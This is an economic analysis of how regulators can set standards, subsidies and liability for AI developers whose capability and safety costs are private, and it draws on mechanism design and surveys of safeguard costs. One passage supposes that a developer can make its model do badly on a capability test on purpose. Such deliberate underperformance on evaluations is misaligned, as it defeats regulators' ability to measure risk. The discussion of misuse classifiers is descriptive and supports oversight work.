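# Regulating AI developers that differ in both capability and safety cost

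## What does a regulator need to know about an AI developer, and what can it not see?

AI regulation consists of the rules, payments and penalties that public authorities use to influence how companies build and release AI systems. Much of it concerns safety work, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities before release, guarding them against theft and misuse, paying for research on making them behave as intended, and delaying a release until such work is complete. Developers differ a good deal, so the same amount of safety work may be sensible for one, wasteful for another and far too little for a third. A developer also usually knows more about itself than its regulator does.

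Economists have studied this sort of problem since the 1970s, often for electricity networks, telephone companies and government suppliers. They use mechanism design, the study of how to set rules for people who hold private information. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's economics prize, describes a regulator who cannot easily tell whether a firm is doing its best to keep costs down, or what it would cost the firm to raise quality. The problem is much the same for AI, with safety in place of quality, though other parts of the theory carry over less well.

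### Need and safety cost

How much safety work a developer ought to do depends on two facts about it, its need and its safety cost. *Need* is how much harm a unit of safety work averts at that developer. It presumably rises with *capability*, which is what the developer's systems can do. For example, a test for dangerous biological knowledge averts very little harm at a company whose models lack knowledge of biology. *Safety cost* is what a unit of safety work costs that developer, including delay and lost product value as well as salaries and computing.

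Write q for the amount of safety work, n for need and c for safety cost. Let the harm averted be n·S(q), where S rises with q but ever more slowly. The net gain to society is then n·S(q) − c·q, and it is largest where the next unit of work averts exactly as much harm as it costs:

n·S′(q) = c

The *first-best* is the outcome that satisfies this condition at every developer. A regulator that knew every developer's n and c could reach it. The assumption that S flattens out is common. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes something similar in an illustrative model of competing AI labs, in which a lab that quadruples the share of its computing power devoted to safety learns only one and a half times as fast.

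The right amount of safety work depends on the ratio of a developer's need for it to its safety cost. A developer with twice the need and twice the safety cost of a rival should do the same amount. So a regulator cannot work out the right amount from a perfect measure of need alone, or from an audit of every developer's costs without knowing anything about their models.

The regulator could measure capability and infer safety cost, or the reverse, only if the two moved together in a known way, and there are arguments for both a positive and a negative relationship. In Gan's model, the same chips can serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, so using them for safety means giving up another use. A company whose chips would otherwise earn a great deal gives up more for each unit of safety work, which suggests that capable developers have high safety costs. But a capable developer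 may also have a large safety staff and strong models to help them, which suggests the opposite. There is little evidence on which effect is larger, and this report discusses it later.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) note in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that AI providers typically keep their datasets, architectures, weights and training procedures private, often as trade secrets. They assume that a regulator can only query the finished system and look at its answers. The regulator sees only a finite number of these answers, so a model that fails on one sample of test questions may pass on another.

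Capability may be easier to hide than to fake. *Multidimensional Screening, Affiliation, and Full Separation* (Blackorby and Szalay, 2007) studies a producer that can deliver goods below its best quality but not above it. Similarly, a developer facing a capability test can make its model do badly on purpose but cannot make it solve problems that are beyond it. The analogy covers only demonstrations. A developer can still exaggerate in a written forecast of what its next model will do, and nobody can use a benchmark to check its account of what a delayed launch would cost.

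### The two roles of capability

A more capable developer earns more profit, because stronger systems win customers and sometimes whole markets. Its systems could also do more harm, so its safety work averts more harm. The effect on profit shapes what the developer wants, while the effect on harm shapes what the public should want from the developer. Arguments about AI regulation can easily confuse the two effects, and not all formal models include both.

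Gan's model does. Labs there compete for a commercial prize that an earlier arrival makes more likely, and the danger at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S)

Here F is capability on a scale from 0 to 1, and Ḟ is the speed at which it grows. The term h is the danger of using a model of that capability, k is the danger of training a stronger one, and S (a different S from the one above) is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the baseline rate multiplies the danger at every later level by about 0.36. Because this cut is proportional, a year of research averts more harm where the danger is greater, and Gan's calibration places three quarters of the total danger in the upper half of the capability scale. This is another form of the assumption that need rises with capability. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The model also holds safety effort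 fixed, so it cannot be used to study developers whose safety costs differ.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also treats capability as a source of both profit and risk. Two firms choose how fast to develop. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, while the risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm exceeds a safety threshold. The less capable firm therefore earns more as it improves but adds no risk until it overtakes its rival.

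The best-known early model of an AI race, which Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016, includes only the profit role. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each competitor has a capability that determines how quickly it could build transformative AI without precautions, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, so a very capable winner is no more dangerous than a weak one that took the same care, and need, as used here, does not vary.

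Garrett and Panova (2026), in *Regulating investments when both costs and need are private*, leave out the profit role instead. They model an electricity network that knows better than its regulator how likely a new line is to prove useful. The regulator cares directly only about usefulness, and the network only about cost. This is the closest formal model to the AI problem, since its two hidden traits correspond to need and safety cost. But a network earns nothing extra when its line proves useful, whereas an AI developer with high need, on the assumption above, also has valuable products. Any result that depends on the firm's indifference to need therefore needs rechecking before anyone applies it to AI.

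### Four developers

Garrett and Panova keep their problem manageable by letting each trait take two values, which makes four kinds of firm. The same device gives four AI developers, named by safety cost first and need second:

- *Cheap-high* has powerful systems and an experienced safety team that can test each new model at little extra expense.
- *Costly-high* has equally powerful systems, but every month of testing forfeits a great deal of revenue.
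- *Cheap-low* sells modest systems, and standard tests that are quick to run cover most of what could go wrong.
- *Costly-low* also sells modest systems. It has no safety staff and would have to buy in expertise for even simple checks.

These four cases are invented and may not be equally common. Garrett and Panova assume that cost and need are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one does not help predict the other. This assumption is convenient in their setting, but whether it holds for AI is an open question.

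If the regulator could tell the four types of developer apart, it would require the most safety from the high-capability type with low safety costs and the least from the low-capability type with high safety costs. Which of the other two should do more depends on whether the need for safety or its cost varies more across types.

### What the regulator can set

An *instrument* is a single tool that the regulator controls. A reporting duty, for example, requires a developer to disclose information such as test results or serious incidents. It changes what the regulator knows but not how much safety work gets done, unless disclosure embarrasses or frightens somebody into doing more.

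A tax or subsidy changes the price of safety. If the regulator refunds a fifth of what a developer spends on safety testing, testing becomes a fifth cheaper, and the developer decides how much to buy. A standard instead restricts the quantity directly. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a standard in its simplest form, as a minimum safety investment for two players, a generalist that builds a technology and a specialist that adapts it. They can invest more than the minimum but not less. The model treats performance and safety as separate attributes, and each player pays for what it invests.

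Liability requires a developer to pay for harm it has caused. It is the only policy tool discussed here that makes capability's effect on harm a direct cost to the developer, at least until the damage exceeds what the company owns.

### The vocabulary of screening

A developer's *type* is the full list of its privately known traits, so "costly-high" is a type. Singh and colleagues instead use the word to mean the whole probability distribution of the test evidence that a provider's system would generate.

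A *menu* is a set of contracts or regimes from which each developer picks one, for instance either a detailed testing programme with a subsidy or a short checklist without one. *Screening* means designing the menu so that developers' choices reveal their types. If only developers with low safety costs find the subsidised programme worth taking, the regulator can infer that a developer who signs up for it has low safety costs.

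A menu is *incentive compatible* when no developer gains by choosing the option meant for another type. If developers that report weak systems get the short checklist, for example, the menu is not incentive compatible if cheap-high would rather report weak systems to get it. With four types, the regulator has to rule out twelve such misreports, since each type could imitate any of the other three. A developer gains by understating its need for safety work when safety duties are a burden, and by overstating it when the regulator pays generously for that work. Garrett and Panova describe such overstatement among utilities as the "gold plating" of assets that nobody is likely to need.

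The *participation constraint* requires that a developer do at least as well inside the scheme as outside it. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and, as Gan notes, sets no penalties, so a signatory that found its audits too expensive could stop cooperating. Garrett and Panova impose a stricter condition, that the firm must never make a loss even if its investment proves useless, because a firm that risked a loss would be expensive to finance. Regulators give networks this protection because the power supply has to continue, and it is doubtful whether AI developers deserve it too.

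An *information rent* is the profit a regulator must leave a developer so that it does not misstate its type. Suppose a unit of safety work costs one developer $2 million and another $5 million, and the regulator pays the high-cost developer $50 million for ten units, which just covers its cost. The low-cost developer could claim to be high-cost, do the same ten units for $20 million and keep $30 million. To get it to report its cost truthfully, the regulator must offer it an option that leaves it at least $30 million in profit. The rent need not be cash, which many regulators have no power to pay. It could instead be lighter duties elsewhere or faster approval.

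*Pooling* means treating different types the same way because separating them is impossible or too expensive. Blackorby and Szalay call it bunching and observe that it is common in the best schemes when firms differ in more than one way. A single testing rule for costly-high and cheap-low developers would be an example.

### Why truthful reports are enough

The regulator could use questionnaires, auctions, negotiations, staged licences or any mixture of these, and developers might respond to each with some mix of honesty and bluff. No analyst could examine every possibility, but the *revelation principle* makes that unnecessary. If a scheme produces some outcome once every participant has settled on its best strategy, then a simpler scheme, in which participants just report their types and have no reason to lie, can produce the same outcome.

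The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives a short proof. Suppose that under a given scheme, a developer of type t does best by sending some message m(t), which may be misleading. The regulator can replace that scheme with a form that asks only for the developer's type, and give a developer that reports t whatever m(t) would have brought under the old scheme. A costly-low developer that preferred its own message to the cheap-high developer's message must now prefer reporting "costly-low" to reporting "cheap-high", because the outcomes are the same as before. The same reasoning applies to every type, so no developer gains by lying about its type.

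*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007) gives an example of why this is useful. A seller owns an object worth $0 or $80 to him, and a buyer values it at $100 or $20. Each value is equally likely, and only its owner knows it. A mediator asks both for their values and recommends a sale at the midpoint whenever the buyer's is higher. If a seller who values the object at $0 expects the buyer to be honest, telling the truth gets him $10 or $50, an average of $30. Claiming $80 gets him $90 half the time and no sale otherwise, an average of $45. He does better by lying, so this seemingly fair rule is not incentive compatible.

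Myerson needs to search only among honest rules to find a better one. If the rule treats both sides alike, two numbers describe it: the chance q of a sale when one side is eager and the other reluctant, and the profit y that the eager side makes on that sale. The reluctant side takes part only if y is at most 20, and the eager side stays honest only if q is at most 25/(50 − y). The largest chance of a sale that meets both conditions is 5/6, at y = 20. Searching only among honest rules reduces an open-ended bargaining question to two inequalities, and the problem of a regulator and its developers can be simplified in the same way.

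The principle does not imply that real companies will be candid, and it depends on some strong conditions. Myerson assumes a trustworthy mediator, but a regulator that learns this year that a developer's safety work is cheap may be tempted to demand more next year. A developer that expects this has a reason to keep quiet now. The principle also guarantees only that honesty is one stable pattern of behaviour under the new scheme, and there may be others with worse outcomes.

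### Hidden traits and hidden actions

Capability and safety cost are traits that a developer has before it is regulated. How carefully it then carries out its safety work is an action. Economists call the problem of hidden traits *adverse selection* and the problem of hidden actions *moral hazard*. In Myerson's shorthand, a scheme must reward honesty about traits and obedience in actions.

A regulator often sees a single cost figure that combines things it needs to know separately. In Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's best-known model, a firm's production cost equals an efficiency trait minus the manager's effort, and the regulator sees only the resulting cost. Similarly, when a developer reports very high safety testing costs, the regulator can't tell whether testing is inherently expensive for that developer or badly run.

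Hidden traits are the main concern from here on. This focus assumes that the regulator can observe exactly how much the firm invests, though not what the investment costs, an assumption Garrett and Panova state openly for the electricity network. An inspector can look at a power line, but it is much harder to tell ten units of careful safety testing from ten units of careless testing. If the regulator cannot tell them apart, it will be unsure what safety work it is getting, even when the developer reports its type truthfully.

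## When does a single instrument fail?

A single instrument works badly when developers don't respond to it, or respond in the opposite direction from the one the regulator wants. Suppose that, for each of the four developers, q units of safety work avert harm worth n·q and cost the developer c·q²/2, both in millions of dollars. Need, n, is 6 for the two high-need developers and 2 for the two low-need ones. Safety cost, c, is 1 for the cheap pair and 2 for the costly pair. Because q is squared, each unit costs more than the one before, as it would for a developer that ran its easiest tests first. All four types are equally common, and payments between regulator and developer cost society nothing. The figures are illustrative, so only the comparisons between them matter.

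After q units of safety work, the next unit averts n in harm and costs c·q, so the best amount is n/c units. The cheap-high developer should do 6 units, for a social gain of 18. The costly-high developer should do 3, for a gain of 9, the cheap-low developer 2, for a gain of 2, and the costly-low developer 1, for a gain of 1. The first-best is the average of these gains, 7.5.

### A standard and a price

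Suppose the regulator knows that these four types exist but cannot tell which developer is which. Any standard it sets must then require the same amount of safety work from every developer. The best uniform standard is the average need divided by the average safety cost, 4/1.5, or about 2.67 units. It yields an average gain of 5.33, which is 71% of the first-best. Cheap-high does less than half of what it should, while costly-low does so much that its safety work costs more than the harm it averts.

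If the regulator sets a price instead, it pays each developer a fixed amount r per unit of safety work. Each developer adds work until the next unit costs it r, which happens at r/c units. The best single rate is 4, the average need. Low-cost developers then do 4 units and high-cost ones do 2, and the average gain rises to 6, or 80% of the first-best.

Units of safety work at each developer, and the average gain, under six arrangements:

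| Arrangement | Cheap-high | Costly-high | Cheap-low | Costly-low | Average gain | Share of first-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7.50 | 100% |
| Uniform standard | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 | 71% |
| Flat subsidy of 4 per unit | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6.00 | 80% |
| Standard graded by known need | 4 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 6.67 | 89% |
| Subsidy graded by known need | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7.50 | 100% |
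| Subsidy graded by self-reported need | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.50 | 60% |

The price beats the standard because a developer takes its own safety cost into account when it decides how much work to do, without having to disclose that cost. In the classic treatment, *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman compared the two instruments for a planner unsure of both costs and benefits. He observed that prices "automatically screen out the high cost producers", who produce less while the low-cost ones produce more.

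Under the flat subsidy, the amount of safety work a developer does depends on its costs but not on its need, because its profit from that work, r·q − c·q²/2, does not depend on n. Cheap-high and cheap-low get the same rate and have the same costs, so each does 4 units, although cheap-high ought to do three times as much as cheap-low. The subsidy's whole gain comes from the two high-need developers, because the extra work done by the two low-need developers costs exactly as much as the harm it averts.

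If a regulator could measure need, it could pay 6 per unit at high-need developers and 2 at low-need ones, and every developer would do the right amount even though the regulator knew nothing about their costs. Measuring need helps a standard less. If the regulator requires 4 units at high-need developers and 1.33 at low-need ones, it still treats low-cost and high-cost developers alike and achieves 89% of the first-best.

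If the regulator has to ask developers for their need, all of them will claim the higher rate. Cheap-low would earn 2 from its safety work if it told the truth and 18 if it lied. The average gain drops to 4.5, so the regulator would do better to pay everyone 4 without asking. A graded standard also fails under self-reporting, because every developer then claims low need. Its average gain is 4.0, or 53% of the first-best. A menu might do better if it attached the higher rate to a condition that low-need developers would refuse.

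One practical drawback of the price is its expense. The flat subsidy pays developers 12 on average to produce a gain of 6. If raising each dollar costs society even 6 or 7 cents beyond the dollar itself, the best flat subsidy is no better than the standard. The regulator could avoid this expense by charging developers for each unit they fall short of a baseline. This would give them the same incentive to provide the next unit, but developers that could leave the scheme might then prefer to leave.

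A regulator that pays by the unit also has to be able to count units. Weitzman gives the example of open-pit mines, where it is very hard to record how much pollutant seeps into the ground but fairly easy to check that the mine has installed a given technology. In such cases, he thinks a price may be at a great disadvantage from the start. AI safety work looks more like the mine than like a metered factory chimney, because careful and careless units are hard to tell apart.

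### How quickly the benefits fall off

The example assumes that the tenth unit of safety work averts as much harm as the first. This favours the price, and it drops the earlier assumption of diminishing returns. Weitzman derived a formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity, which in the present setting is a standard:

Δ = σ²·B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

Here σ² measures how unsure the regulator is about the cost of the next unit, C″ is how fast that cost rises as the firm does more, and B″, which is negative, is how fast the benefit of the next unit changes. The price is better when Δ is positive. Δ has the same sign as C″ + B″, so the price is better when costs curve more sharply than benefits, and the standard is better in the opposite case. Uncertainty about benefits does not appear in the formula because neither instrument responds to it.

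The same rule applies to the four developers. Suppose each unit of work averts b less harm than the one before it. The subsidy then does better than the standard when b is below 1.5, the average value of c, and worse when b is above 1.5.

In practice, a regulator needs to know whether the benefit of additional safety changes abruptly at some level. One of Weitzman's examples is a level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack, where falling slightly short can waste most of the effort. Guarding a model against theft may be similar, because a thief needs only one way in. A regulator that wants several developers to reach a particular level of security should probably just require it. Testing for minor faults seems different, since each further round presumably finds slightly less than the last, and stopping a bit early causes no sharp loss.

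If the cost of each extra unit of safety work hardly rises with the amount, a slightly wrong rate brings far too much work or far too little. Weitzman thought this would often lead planners who were unsure about the shape of the curves to prefer quantities, which are better at preventing very bad mistakes.

### When need and safety cost move together

So far the regulator could infer nothing about a developer's safety cost from its need. Now suppose that only two of the four types exist. In one such industry, every powerful developer has high safety costs and every modest one has low safety costs, so the only types are costly-high and cheap-low. In the other, this pattern is reversed, so the types are cheap-high and costly-low.

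Average gains under the best uniform standard and the best flat subsidy, with their shares of the first-best:

| Types that exist | First-best | Standard | Flat subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.50 | 5.33 (71%) | 6.00 (80%) |
| Costly-high and cheap-low | 5.50 | 5.33 (97%) | 4.17 (76%) |
| Cheap-high and costly-low | 9.50 | 5.33 (56%) | 8.17 (86%) |

The standard produces the same gain in all three industries because that gain depends only on average need and average safety cost, which are the same in all three. The industries differ in how far apart the right amounts of safety work are. The costly-high developer should do 3 units and the cheap-low developer 2, so a standard of 2.67 is nearly right for both. The best subsidy, 3.33 per unit, reverses their order. The costly-high developer does only 1.67 units because safety work is expensive for it, while the cheap-low developer does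 3.33.

In the other industry, the high-capability developer has low safety costs and should do 6 units of safety work, while the low-capability developer has high costs and should do 1. A standard of 2.67 units is too low for the first and too high for the second. Under the best subsidy, 4.67 per unit, they do 4.67 and 2.33 units. Those amounts are still too close together, but the developer with the greater need for safety work now does more because its costs are lower.

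Weitzman covered this possibility in a footnote. If the costs and benefits of the next unit are correlated, the σ² in the second term of his formula becomes σ² − 2κ, where κ is their covariance. A positive κ favours a quantity over a price, because under a price the firm cuts back when its costs are high, which tends to be when its output is worth most.

Bennear (2024), in *Robert N. Stavins (1948–)*, a survey of the environmental economist's work, writes that most readers concluded from Weitzman that uncertainty about benefits is irrelevant to the choice of instrument. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, argued that this conclusion can mislead. He found that, with plausible values, correlation between uncertainty about benefits and uncertainty about costs can overturn the usual case for a price and favour a quantity instead, and that the opposite reversal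 seems less likely.

How much correlation does it take? Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, states the test compactly for an industry with many firms. A tax beats a quota if and only if

1 − 2λ > W

where λ is how much the expected benefit of the next unit rises when its cost is a dollar higher, and W is the steepness of the benefit curve relative to the cost curve. In the example the benefit curve is flat, so W is zero and the standard wins once λ passes one half. That happens when about two thirds of the high-need developers are costly and two thirds of the low-need ones are cheap. An exact calculation gives 67%, so a fairly loose association is enough to reverse the ranking.

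The formulas fit the example less closely than that agreement suggests. In Weitzman's approximation, the subsidy's advantage over the standard is 0.59 with all four types (the true figure is 0.67), −1.19 with costly-high and cheap-low (truly −1.17), and 2.37 with cheap-high and costly-low (truly 2.83). The figures differ because Weitzman assumes that a firm's hidden costs raise or lower the cost of every unit by the same amount, whereas c here changes how fast costs rise. Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, warn that the simple ranking rules depend on Weitzman's assumption. The approximation still ranks the two instruments correctly in this example, but a regulator with real cost data should do the full calculation.

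Whether AI developers resemble the industry that favours a standard is an empirical question that pollution research cannot answer. Karp argues that positive correlation should be the leading case for pollution, and Karp and Traeger give a reason for climate policy. A discovery that makes it cheaper to cut emissions today also makes it cheaper later. Future emissions are then lower, which reduces the damage that a tonne emitted today will do, so costs and damages fall together. This reasoning depends on a pollutant that builds up over decades and concerns change over time, so it does not show that the AI developers with the greatest need for safety work have the highest safety costs.

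Karp's test also assumes many firms, while only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI systems. He finds that when there are few firms, the ranking depends on how many there are and how precise their private information is. Under a tax, each firm in his model considers the damage it suffers from its own emissions. Under a quota with tradable permits, each firm understates its demand to push down the permit price. The details would differ for AI, but a company large enough to influence the terms of a scheme will take that influence into account.

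Developers could also trade their safety obligations, so that one with high costs paid another to do extra work. This would lower the total cost of safety work, but would move it away from the high-cost developers even when they have the greater need for it. More generally, *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that tradable quantities are never the most efficient of the three instruments when the benefits of regulating different goods are independent of one another. The harms averted at different developers are independent in this example.

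### Making developers pay for harm

Liability gives a developer a reason to act on its own need. If it expects to pay for all the harm its systems cause, each unit of safety work saves it n, and it will do n/c units. In the example, this one rule reaches the first-best even though both traits are hidden. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, contrasts liability with a pollution tax. The authority must set the tax before anyone knows how much damage the pollution will do, whereas a court can wait until the harm has occurred.

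The difficulty is that firms may not expect to pay in full. In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The firm knows its own h. The regulator knows only how h varies across firms. The first-best level of care minimises x + p(x)·h, so more dangerous firms should take more care. But victims sue with probability s, and the firm cannot pay more than its assets, a. Under liability it therefore minimises

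x + p(x)·s·min(h, a)

A developer takes too little care if s is below 1 or if its assets, a, are less than the possible harm, h. It still takes more care the more dangerous it is, but once h exceeds a, further danger doesn't change how much it spends on care.

Regulation is flawed because the regulator cannot observe h, the harm each firm might do, so it sets the level of care that would suit a firm with average h. Safer firms then take too much care and more dangerous ones too little. In Shavell's model, firms differ only in h. They have the same assets, the same chance of being sued and the same cost of care.

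In his numerical example, the possible harm is evenly distributed between $10,000 and $100,000, and the best uniform standard requires $86.12 of care. Liability alone does better than this standard when assets are $80,000 and the chance of suit is 90%, and also when assets are $70,000 and the chance is 65%. The standard does better when assets are $60,000 and the chance is 50%.

In the first two cases, using both liability and a standard is better than using either alone. The regulator lowers the standard, to $70 in the first case and $76 in the second, because the more dangerous firms will exceed it anyway for fear of being sued. The standard affects only firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm in the first case, or about $31,000 in the second. In the third case liability adds nothing, because even the most dangerous firm would spend only about $80 to reduce its expected damages,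 less than the standard already requires.

Suppose each of the four developers expects to pay for half the harm it causes. They do 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 units, half the right amounts, and the average gain is 5.63, or 75% of the first-best. If the regulator adds a minimum of 2 units, cheap-high still does 3 and the others move up to 2. The gain rises to 5.88, which is higher than under either liability alone or the best standard alone. As in Shavell's model, the best minimum is lower than the 2.67 units the regulator would require if it had no other instrument.

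Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that this argument relies on courts repeatedly making the same mistake. If victims sue only half the time, courts could double the damages. A firm's expected payment would then equal the harm, unless the doubled damages exceeded its assets. Schmitz proves that if courts set damages this way and all firms have the same wealth, combining liability with regulation is never better than using one alone. Where firms can afford the damages, liability already leads them to take the right amount of care, so a minimum standard that changed their behavior would only make them take too much. Where they can't, a standard high enough to be worthwhile would require more care than liability could induce, so liability would have no effect.

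If each of the four developers pays for only half the harm because half the victims never sue, doubling the damages gets the full 7.5 without a standard, provided the developers can pay. If they pay for only half because they have too little money, larger damages change nothing.

Schmitz finds that differences in wealth provide a more robust reason to use regulation and liability together. Suppose some firms are so poor that regulation would be best for them, while liability would be best for the rich ones. If the regulator must set one standard for all firms, and enough of them are poor, using both instruments works better than using either alone. The standard governs the poor firms, and liability leads many rich ones to do more than it requires. The best standard is again lower than it would be without liability. If the regulator could set a different standard for each level of wealth,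 it would regulate the poor firms and rely on liability for the rich ones, so no firm would need both. Schmitz notes that such a rule might violate the principle of equal protection under the law.

This argument applies only partly to AI. Some AI developers are very rich and others are start-ups, which supports using liability and a standard together. But Schmitz assumes that a firm's wealth is unrelated to how much harm it could do, whereas the richest AI developers probably have some of the most capable systems. A company that could pay many times over for the harm from a defective product might still be unable to pay for a catastrophe. For harms far larger than any developer's assets, liability is too weak to matter much, so regulators have to rely on the standard. For smaller harms that victims can trace to a developer, liability has the advantage that the developer knows its own systems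 best.

Liability alone can also fail when the regulator knows something about the risk that firms do not, a case Shavell covers in an extension of his model. A firm that underestimates the harm takes too little care even if it would have to pay for all the damage, and a standard can correct this. AI developers disagree widely about how dangerous their systems are, so the threat of damages may have the least effect on the most optimistic developers.

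Courts cannot fully compensate someone who has died. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* (2019) shows that in such cases the best policy may be to combine regulation with liability for negligence. It is then efficient to set the regulatory standard below the level of care that courts require, so a firm can comply with the regulations and still be negligent. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations that bear on the choice between liability and regulation. One of them, administrative cost, favours liability because courts are needed only after harm has occurred, whereas inspectors have to visit firms that would never have hurt anyone.

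### One instrument for each target?

In the 1950s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets. A central bank, for example, cannot expect to control both inflation and the exchange rate with the interest rate alone. The same reasoning seems to imply that a regulator needs two instruments when developers have two hidden traits, capability and safety cost.

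The example of the four developers shows that counting in this way can mislead. The four targets are the right amounts of work at each developer, and a regulator that knew everything could hit them with four separate standards. Two subsidy rates graded by known need also hit all four, though two standards graded by the same measure do not. Full liability hits all four with a single rule. These arrangements differ in how much they rely on what developers know. A subsidy leaves each developer to account for its own safety cost, and full liability leaves it to account for its need as well.

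The rule can also suggest too few instruments. Shavell's regulator has one aim, to get each firm to take the right amount of care, but two instruments often serve it better than one because each has a different defect. Schmitz replies that if the regulator can repair the defect in one, it may not need the other. So a regulator thinking of adding an instrument should ask what error the existing ones leave, and whether fixing one of them would be simpler.

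In the example, liability and a flat subsidy work better together than either does alone. If developers expect to pay for half the harm they cause, liability alone leaves high-need developers 3 per unit short of the right incentive and low-need developers 1 per unit short. A flat subsidy of 2 per unit makes up the average shortfall. The combination achieves 95% of the first-best, compared with 75% for the same liability alone and 80% for the best flat subsidy alone. The regulator still does not need to know any developer's type, but it does need a fair idea of what share of the harm developers expect to pay for.

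Governments combine instruments, though not always for these reasons. Bennear describes her 2007 study with Stavins on energy efficiency, toxic chemicals and fisheries. They concluded that using several instruments may be justified when markets fail in several ways at once, or when an outside constraint rules out the obvious remedy. They also found little research to support the particular combinations in use.

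## Do more capable developers face higher or lower safety costs?

For the four developers, even a weak positive correlation between need and safety cost made a uniform standard better than a flat subsidy. It is hard to tell whether real AI developers show this correlation, because outsiders publish a lot about capability, but each piece of evidence on safety cost covers only one kind of safety work.

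### How far apart developers are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. In figures to May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, while the best Chinese models score between 150 and 152. The margins of error are wide (156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro), so the order of models with similar scores means little.

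Some developers release *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points. The two figures don't quite match. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it notes that its data are imperfect.

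General scores are only a rough guide to need, which depends on what a model could do in dangerous areas. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models was 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months for the later GLM-5.3.

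Even a short lag can mean a large difference in potential harm if capability jumps. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in two closed models in April 2026, and it does not claim that open-weight models will repeat them on the same schedule. But a model behind the frontier may still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A second-tier developer's need for safety measures may therefore be low only compared with the leaders'.

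### What safeguards cost to run

A misuse classifier is a model that monitors conversations with the main model and blocks those that seek dangerous help, such as instructions for a chemical weapon. In 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that such a system added 23.7% to computing costs. A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that a replacement would add about 1% if applied to the traffic of its Claude Opus 4 model. The new system refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, whereas the old one raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

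Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain where the saving came from. They first made the classifier read both sides of a conversation, which caught more attacks but cost 50% more than the old system. Then they put a much cheaper check in front of it, a linear probe that reads numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. They estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a fragment of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe sends only 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier. The finished system costs 3.5% as much as the old one, which fits Anthropic's figure, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

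Filtering dangerous material out of training data also takes relatively little computing. *Deep Ignorance (2025)* found that its most thorough filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and a lighter one added 0.61%. About half of the thorough filter's computing went into generating synthetic data, which is done up front and need not grow in proportion to the training run. The percentages imply a training run of about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly a two-thousandth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, so they may not apply to frontier models.

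Both safeguards probably cost large developers proportionally less. The same small classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of an expensive model than to that of a cheap one. Cunningham and colleagues also had people attack their system for over 1,700 hours, and a developer with few customers would find the expense of such testing harder to spread. But when a safeguard adds only 1% to costs, even a threefold difference between developers amounts to a few percentage points.

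### Costs that stay fixed and costs that grow

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models would cost. The rules were stricter than the alternatives then under negotiation, and they are not the final Act. The estimates are still useful because they separate the parts of the bill and follow each across model sizes:

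| Cost per model | Trained with 10²⁴ operations | Trained with 10²⁶ operations | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 | 1.8 times |
| External evaluations | €101,162 | €410,201 | 4.1 times |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | none |
| Total compliance cost | €823,662 | €1,414,243 | 1.7 times |
| Total investment in the model | €61 million | €1,993 million | 33 times |

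Compliance costs fall from 1.34% of investment to 0.07% because investment grows much faster than they do. This result depends partly on The Future Society's assumption that internal evaluations take a third longer for every tenfold increase in training compute. The Future Society was also arguing for stricter rules, and its figures leave out the cost of delay.

Other European estimates suggest a much heavier burden, mainly because they concern smaller products. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation (2026)* cites one estimate of up to 17% of an AI system's total cost and another of up to €400,000 for some kinds of system. A €400,000 compliance cost is 17% of a €2.4 million project but only 0.02% of the cost of the largest model in the table.

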